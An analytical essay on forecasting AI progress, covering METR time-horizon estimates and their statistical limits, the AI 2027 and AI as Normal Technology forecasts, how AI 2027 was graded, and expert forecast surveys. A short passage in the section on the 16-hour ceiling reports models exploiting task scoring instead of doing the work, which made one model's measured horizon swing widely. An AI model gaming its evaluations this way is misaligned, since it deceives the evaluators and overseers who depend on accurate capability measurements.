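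For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If both points lie on one curve, β is about 0.57, and each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for 25-minute tasks, 1 to 1 for 137-minute tasks and about 1 to 3 for nine-hour tasks. On the same curve, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

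A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

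METR doesn't use release dates in these calculations. It plots the resulting horizons against release dates afterwards, so nothing in the method forces the trend to be exponential.

### The measurements so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table combines some of these estimates with METR's figures for two later models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
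|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours or more | Outside the reliable range |

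On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of growth, which is small compared with the intervals in the table.

### Three ways to continue the series

The simplest continuation is exponential, with a constant doubling time. In an accelerating curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite after about 3.6 years.

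An AI that could complete any task people can complete, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build such an AI, horizons must at some stage grow faster than any exponential, although that stage may not have begun.

Growth could also follow an S-curve, which, as one team in the 2022 tournament pointed out, looks exponential before it levels off. In its standard form, with horizon H, ceiling K and initial growth rate r,

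growth rate = r × (1 − H / K)

On an S-curve, the growth rate is still 90% of its initial value when the horizon reaches 10% of its ceiling, and it falls to half only when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so a slowdown of less than about a fifth would be hard to detect. Growth slows by a fifth when the horizon reaches a fifth of its ceiling. If the initial doubling time is 131 days, the horizon then reaches half its ceiling only about nine months later.

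All three curves in the next table start at Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, with a doubling time of 131 days. The table also uses two invented values, the 10% acceleration from the example above and an S-curve ceiling of 167 hours, roughly a month of work.

| Date | S-curve | Steady exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 31 hours | 37 hours | 46 hours |
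| November 2027 | 102 hours | 254 hours | 1,130 hours |
| November 2028 | 153 hours | 1,750 hours | about 780,000 hours |

After one year the highest figure is only 1.5 times the lowest, while the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 4.3. If METR measured the next model with the same precision and got exactly 46 hours, the result would favor acceleration over steady growth by only about 1.2 to 1, the same likelihood ratio as the benchmark pass that both camps expected in the opening example. After three years the accelerating curve has reached tasks that take nearly 400 working years, and even a rough measurement would distinguish it from the others.

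METR uses an exponential because that curve fit the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a type of accelerating curve. It rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The second reason is a good one for not estimating a ceiling from these data. But an S-curve would also show no slowdown at this stage, so the first reason hardly counts against one.

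In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, attributes much of the recent advance to tools added around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check their work, rather than to larger models. If these tools gave a one-time boost, growth could slow and the curve could bend once most of that boost has been used up, unless developers keep finding comparable improvements.

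### Has growth already sped up?

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In the January 2026 update, the doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. A growth rate that keeps rising would produce this pattern, but so would one that rose once, around 2023 or 2024, and then stayed constant.

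Some of the apparent speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. These changes lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set better, but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

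The longest tasks are a particular weakness, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. If experts guessed twice the true length for the rest, the newest models' horizons could be up to one doubling too high while older models' stayed the same. Growth would then appear to accelerate when it had not. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed too few people, that they were not representative, and that the tasks are unrealistic. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. An error that varies with task length can change the shape of the curve. But if METR overstated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too high and the doubling time would still be correct.

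The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some jobs that would take people an extremely long time, yet struggles with some simple spatial puzzles. Using METR's results for 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

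Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding may strengthen the case that AI's underlying ability has accelerated. According to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), the leading horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the next 14 months. AI thus took longer to cross the mostly easy stretch from 4 to 40 minutes than the harder stretch from 40 minutes to 12 hours. This inference is rough, because the 12-hour figure is very uncertain and the new statistical model also changes some of the horizons.

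In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve published with the *AI 2027* scenario, which put that horizon at 4 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 4 hours in time would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. According to Naam, METR's 80% horizon did reach 4 hours in early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, so the curve's date was months too early. A similar curve with a later start could fit both measurements, but so could an exponential with a short doubling time. The missed date therefore counted against one version of the accelerating curve more than against acceleration itself.

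### How long two growth rates take to separate

Even two steady exponentials take a while to distinguish. Starting again from 320 minutes in November 2025, doubling times of 131 and 196.5 days give the following horizons a year later:

- 320 × 2^(365 / 131) ≈ 2,210 minutes, or 37 hours
- 320 × 2^(365 / 196.5) ≈ 1,160 minutes, or 19 hours

The two horizons differ by a factor of 1.9. The gap would reach a factor of 4.3, the width of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, only after about 2.3 years, in early 2028. The two horizons would then be about 420 and 98 hours.

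A measurement can still favor one rate before the gap is that wide. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and is as wide as the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a result of 37 hours in November 2026 would favor the faster rate by about 4.5 to 1. With the much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1. A result of 27 hours, midway between the two forecasts on this scale, would favor neither rate.

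Fitting a line to many models separates the rates sooner, because errors in individual measurements partly cancel. If a new leading model appeared every two months and METR measured each as precisely as it measured Claude Opus 4.5, with independent errors, nine models over 16 months would separate the two rates by slightly more than two standard errors. In practice the errors are not independent, because METR tests every model on the same tasks and one mistimed task can affect several horizons.

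*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line to leading models since 2019 and another to those since 2023, and extends both to horizons of a working day, week, month and year. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation 10,000 times with resampled sets of models. The resulting ranges reflect which models happen to be in the sample, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

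Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, METR's three doubling times would reach the paper's longer thresholds on these dates:

| Horizon | Doubling every 88.6 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week's work) | August 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month's work) | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | December 2027 | December 2028 | July 2030 |

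Even at the slowest rate, AI reaches year-long tasks in 2030. So someone who expects AGI around 2050 can't defend that date just by preferring the seven-month doubling time. They must either expect growth to slow a lot or think that an AI could do a year's work of this kind and still be far from AGI.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded task set "nearly saturated". When a model solves many of the longest tasks, its 50% length is near or beyond the longest task in the set, and a few extra successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

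This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The ceiling came too early to tell the two steady growth rates apart. A doubling time of 131 days would have put the horizon at 16 hours in June 2026, only 1.4 times the 11 hours implied by a doubling time of 196.5 days. Leaving out models above 16 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does, may also make recent growth look slower than it is, because the excluded models have the highest estimates.

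The ceiling also makes forecasts harder to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The old set of tasks can show that AI has passed roughly her 20th percentile, but it can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, so it can't show whether her median was too low.

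Cheating by models makes the problem worse. Before METR publishes a horizon, reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got a horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs. At a doubling time of 131 days, growth from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24, would take about 20 months.

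Marcus points out that METR's existing tasks leave plenty of room if it requires 80% success instead of 50%. At that standard, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is 4 hours, well within the tasks' range. But that is only two doublings below 16 hours, so the stricter standard would postpone the problem by about nine months at the same rate of growth.

Another way around the ceiling is to estimate horizons from broader measures of ability. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he meant a 50% horizon, his estimate agrees with the 37 hours from a 131-day doubling time. But it is not an independent check on the curve's shape, because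 with a fixed number of points per doubling, a steadily rising index always produces exponential growth in the estimated horizon. A faster rise in the index, which METR found at Anthropic, also automatically produces a shorter doubling time.

### Longer tasks and tasks without clear answers

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI is weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

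In one of the new tasks, AI models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train AI on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A forecaster who expects abilities to carry over from the first kind of work to the second has reason to extend the coding trend towards AGI, but one who doubts this can accept the whole trend and keep a long timeline.

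The evaluation-design task can't yet settle this. A model about to succeed and one decades away could both score zero, so a zero shows as little about growth as a perfect score does. The task will help only once some AI designs are useful and METR can track how quickly the number of useful designs rises.

Naam looks at real work instead. He puts the 80% horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests, and at about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on the benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A constant gap of 33 times would delay AGI by less than two years, since it equals about five doublings at 131 days each. The delay would be much longer if the gap kept growing, as Naam says it did between June and October 2026. But a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by a factor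 of only 1.9 in four months, and a change in the kind of work that researchers give to AI could hide that much growth.

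## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: where their predictions part

Forecasters who agree about METR's trend can still disagree about its effects on the world. The best-known statements of the opposing views appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over AI research and surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and argues that its large effects will take decades. Three months later, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

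### Two accounts of what better AI leads to

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. Their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The story departs from those trends in 2027, when AI does enough of the research to accelerate it. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Algorithms then improve four times as fast as they would without AI, and ten times as fast by June.

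The March 2027 date depends heavily on acceleration. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from a time horizon of 30 minutes that doubles in four months, with each later doubling 15% easier, and thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of slightly over a year. Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings. If "15% easier" means that each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, the 12 doublings take 23 months, from April 2025 to March 2027. If every doubling took four months, they would end in April 2029.

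In the rival essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the making of products, people's decisions to use them, and the slower spread of their use through society. Benchmarks measure only progress in methods. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of law much more than the practical skills of a lawyer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms, social norms and laws may need to change for a disruptive technology to spread.

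Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", as they wrote in a September 2025 guide to "AI as Normal Technology". They also think that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. That implies a long AGI timeline, although their argument is mainly about AI's effects.

### What each side expected from 2025 to 2027

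"AI 2027" makes many dated predictions, while "AI as Normal Technology" makes few. The table includes two later statements of the normal-technology view, one from the guide and one from an essay that both sides wrote together.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025; existing trends continue through 2026 | No dated scores; high scores are weak evidence of usefulness | Little conflict |
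| Coding agents | 2025: useful but unreliable. Early 2026: algorithms improve 50% faster. March 2027: superhuman coder | No dated forecast | Conflict only in 2027 |
| Leading company's annual revenue | 2025: $18 billion. 2026: $55 billion | No figure | One side silent |
| Adoption | 2025: personal assistants struggle to find users. 2026: slow in government. July 2027: a cheap AI remote worker goes on sale | Gradual, over decades, and slow in safety-critical areas | Conflict mainly in 2027 |
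| Jobs | Late 2026: turmoil for junior programmers, new work managing AI. July 2027: a public AI outperforms OpenBrain's typical employee | The world in 2027 is "pretty much like" 2025; much work remains for people, including controlling AI | Some conflict in 2026, clear conflict in 2027 |

Even the jobs forecasts for 2026 overlap. In *AI 2027*, people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to manage AI. Narayanan summed up his outlook for labor as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

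The sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor measure how much people use AI and for what. They note that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. They also observe that each side has grown more certain of its interpretation as more data has arrived. If so, adoption figures will not settle the dispute until the two sides agree on which figures matter.

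### What both sides accepted in November 2025

The two-day search took place in July 2025 at a workshop hosted by CSET, a think tank. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed the resulting agreements in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published in November. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, joined them, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

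All of them thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed it up only moderately, because the remaining parts would hold it back. They thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world to look much as it did in 2025 until strong AGI arrived.

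High benchmark scores and moderately faster research are therefore weak evidence for either side. So are continued failures at everyday tasks.

But the wording may make the agreement look closer than it was. Two people can agree that something is possible while one gives it a 10% chance and the other 60%. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, and the three accepted the claim about 2029 "only barely". If, hypothetically, Kokotajlo gave strong AGI before 2029 a 40% chance and Narayanan gave it 2%, both could truthfully say "probably not". Its arrival by then would favor Kokotajlo's forecast by 20 to 1, while its absence would favor Narayanan's by only about 1.6 to 1.

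### How *AI 2027* scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. They combined the results by category and got overall figures of 58% to 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%.

The individual results varied widely:

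- The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, not to 85%, so it made about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. In the scenario, leading companies reached that level in June, so the rise took about three times as long as predicted.
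- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published graph.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were on pace. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and personal assistants struggled to find users. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that the leading US companies were at most two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario, and that AI was less useful than predicted for research work other than coding.

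Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded AI 2027's predictions for a second time in August 2026. It put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The scenario's account of coding in early 2026 had held up well, but China had apparently not merged its AI projects under state direction, as the scenario had predicted it would. The biggest quantitative error was in the forecast of public attention to AI.

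Kokotajlo made similar mistakes in his 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast with one of them. This is a reason to trust his forecasts of AI's abilities more than his forecasts of its effects on society, the main subject of dispute between the two sides.

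### The problem of grading one's own forecast

The forecasters chose the measures, the data and the averaging method themselves, and these choices affect the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the first overall figure to 75%, or to 84% using the median. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result.

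Other choices are harder to assess, such as which predicted curve to use. The time horizon graph published with the scenario contained an error. Horizons were growing at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected curve from the same model. The correction may be right, but readers in 2025 saw the faster, uncorrected curve.

AI 2027's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research scored only about 17%. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the forecasters had changed their minds about the starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was close to the old one for early 2025. The low score therefore shows that AI was less useful than the forecasters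 had believed, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI's usefulness grew.

The second grading also left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest. This could account for part of the rise from 65% to 75%. But the graders also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule, so the net effect is unclear. They also wondered whether they should have measured public attention differently, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it did in the survey they chose. An independent grader who chose the measures in advance would have less reason for such doubts.

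### What a pace of 65% to 75% implies

A pace below 100% did not necessarily mean that AI was progressing more slowly than Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected, because the *AI 2027* scenario was faster than their medians. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. The scenario takes about 33 months from publication to reach AI that surpasses everyone. A constant pace of about 85% would reach that point in mid-2028, and a pace of about 44% would reach it in mid-2031. So 65% was slower than Kokotajlo's median implied but faster than Lifland's and Larsen's medians implied.

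Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the scenario's time intervals by this pace to get dates. In the scenario, coding becomes fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

- At 65%, the 21 months become 32 and the 33 months become 51, giving late 2027 and mid-2029.
- At 75%, they become 28 and 44, giving about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

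In the first grading, Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these dates fall within ten years, so the measured pace is consistent with a delayed short timeline.

However, this calculation assumes that the scenario's second half will happen. The results so far come from the period before AI takes over AI research, when both sides expect AI to improve and the economy to change gradually. Even if progress up to that point matched 100% of the scenario's pace, that would not show that research will then speed up tenfold or that companies will quickly replace their staff.

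For the same reason, the pace is only weak evidence against the normal technology view. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone with short timelines thought any pace between 50% and 100% equally likely, while someone who expected slow diffusion thought any pace between 30% and 100% equally likely. The first would give a 40% probability to a pace between 60% and 80%, and the second would give it 29%. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, which would raise an observer's probability of short timelines from 50% to 58%.

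Slow benchmark progress would have been ambiguous too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence, a milestone similar to AGI, before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But people can also have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards that milestone, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Low scores would have supported a long timeline based on expecting slow benchmark progress, but not one based on doubts about what benchmarks measure.

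Revenue so far does little to separate the two views, even though it reflects whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for. It has grown slightly faster than in the AI 2027 scenario, but $20 billion a year was less than 0.02% of world output. A technology that takes decades to spread could easily earn that much early on.

### What would change each side's mind

The joint essay promised further work on measures that would distinguish the two futures. In a comment, a reader asked which observations over the next two or three years would most change each side's view. Both sides have given partial answers elsewhere.

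In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch through the end of the year. In AI 2027, the leading company ends 2026 with $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. In a later reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders reported that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation now looked about on track.

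Time horizons are a less useful marker. If AI keeps pace with the scenario, AI 2027's older model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while a trajectory built in the newer model gives about a working year. A 120-hour horizon would be on schedule by the older model but about four doublings behind by the newer one. Both horizons also far exceed the 16 hours METR could reliably measure with its original tasks.

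Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that, even with these measures, it would be hard at the end of 2026 to be highly confident whether a take-off would begin in 2027. They move their dates gradually as the pace of progress changes, so they have not named a single result that would make them give up short timelines. Since August 2026, their forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a missed date will be weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

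Narayanan and Kapoor have been clearer about what should not change anyone's mind than about what should. In their guide they wrote that neither the disappointment many people felt over GPT-5 nor a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should count for or against their view. Their clearest condition for the view having failed is that developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, by about 2035, but that evidence would arrive only when AGI does.

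Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This could happen earlier, but they doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both these "speed limits" and the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* barely mentioned self-improvement, which is central to his own forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it was not a crux for them. A measured acceleration of AI research, such as METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026, should therefore change the views of Alexander's side more than theirs.

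According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. But Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted that such assistants would struggle in 2025, and in the joint essay both sides thought they might remain unreliable until the end of 2029. A success would have been striking, but an observer would learn little from a failure because both sides could accept it.

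Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted, without giving a date, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that human evolution never selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes largely from tools and training, and that the events are too unpredictable to leave much room for improvement. A contest between AI and human forecasters could test the forecasting prediction, but the two sides would first have to agree on which tools the people may use.

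The two sides' joint statement that strong AGI will "probably not" arrive before 2029 is now a better test than when they wrote it. Some of Lifland and colleagues very likely no longer believe it, since their November 2026 forecasts for a similar milestone before 2028 ran as high as 65%. If Narayanan and Kapoor still do, the two sides now clearly disagree, and the outcome could settle the question within about two years unless someone slows AI down first.

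## Expert panel forecasts since 2025

It won't be known for a while whether strong AGI arrives before 2029, but regular surveys could already show whether people who expect AGI at different dates also expect different things from the next year. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has questioned experts about once a month since June 2025. Its experts and superforecasters mostly agree about the near term, but the institute does not seem to have published a comparison of panelists who expect AGI early with those who expect it late. AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran forecasting surveys for 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AGI earlier predicted higher benchmark scores but were no more accurate than the rest.

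### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues invited the kinds of experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Of the 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

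People who join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed.

The groups were compared on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly means faster progress. Experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of these, and superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26%. The public expected less progress than experts on 71%.

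The four kinds of experts hardly differed in their forecasts. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 5%. Individual experts disagreed widely, however, so profession is a poor predictor of what a person expects. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

Superforecasters expected less than experts from self-driving cars but more from AI-discovered drugs. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

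### The spring 2026 forecasts

The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives each group's median answers and the doubling times they imply, assuming "2030" means the middle of that year.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
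| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time, April to December 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time from then until 8 hours | 34 months | 15 months | 89 months |

All three groups expected horizons to grow at about METR's long-run rate for the rest of 2026 and much more slowly after that, but they disagreed about the size of the slowdown. The implied doubling times are rough because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people.

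The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Naam gives four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three groups' medians. If the horizon doubled every 196.5 days from METR's figure, the slowest of METR's estimated rates, it would reach about seven hours by the end of 2026. All three medians would then be too low by a factor of about two, so the result would hardly favor any group's forecast over the others.

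The eight-hour question separates the groups better. METR's May figure would reach eight hours in February 2027 if it doubled every 196.5 days, and in November 2026 if it doubled every 131 days. Reaching eight hours in early 2027 would be about a year earlier than the superforecasters' median forecast, three years earlier than the experts' and ten years earlier than the public's. The superforecasters also gave the earlier median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, but only by three years (2047 against 2050).

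### What group medians can hide

Group medians do not show whether people with early AGI dates expected a different near-term result from people with late ones. For example, half the panel might expect AGI around 2033 and the other half around 2065. If both halves forecast an 80% horizon of about 3.4 hours, the actual horizon will not help decide between them. If the first half's forecasts instead center on 4.6 hours and the second half's on 2.5, the panel's median could still be about 3.4, but an actual horizon of five hours would support the earlier AGI dates.

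The institute has the data to tell these cases apart. It asked about AGI dates and time horizons in the same survey, and it can track individual panelists, as it did over nine months when it compared 264 panelists' views of AI's long-term impact. However, it does not seem to have published a correlation between panelists' AGI dates and their near-term forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues plan to study whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different long-range views. That is a separate question, because in the second imaginary case, both halves would be about equally accurate if the horizon were 3.4 hours, even though their forecasts differed widely.

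### The AI Digest surveys

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes AI Digest's survey for 2025, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Respondents forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025 and said when they expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

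Epoch AI published the results. The starting figures below are those that respondents saw before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
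| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
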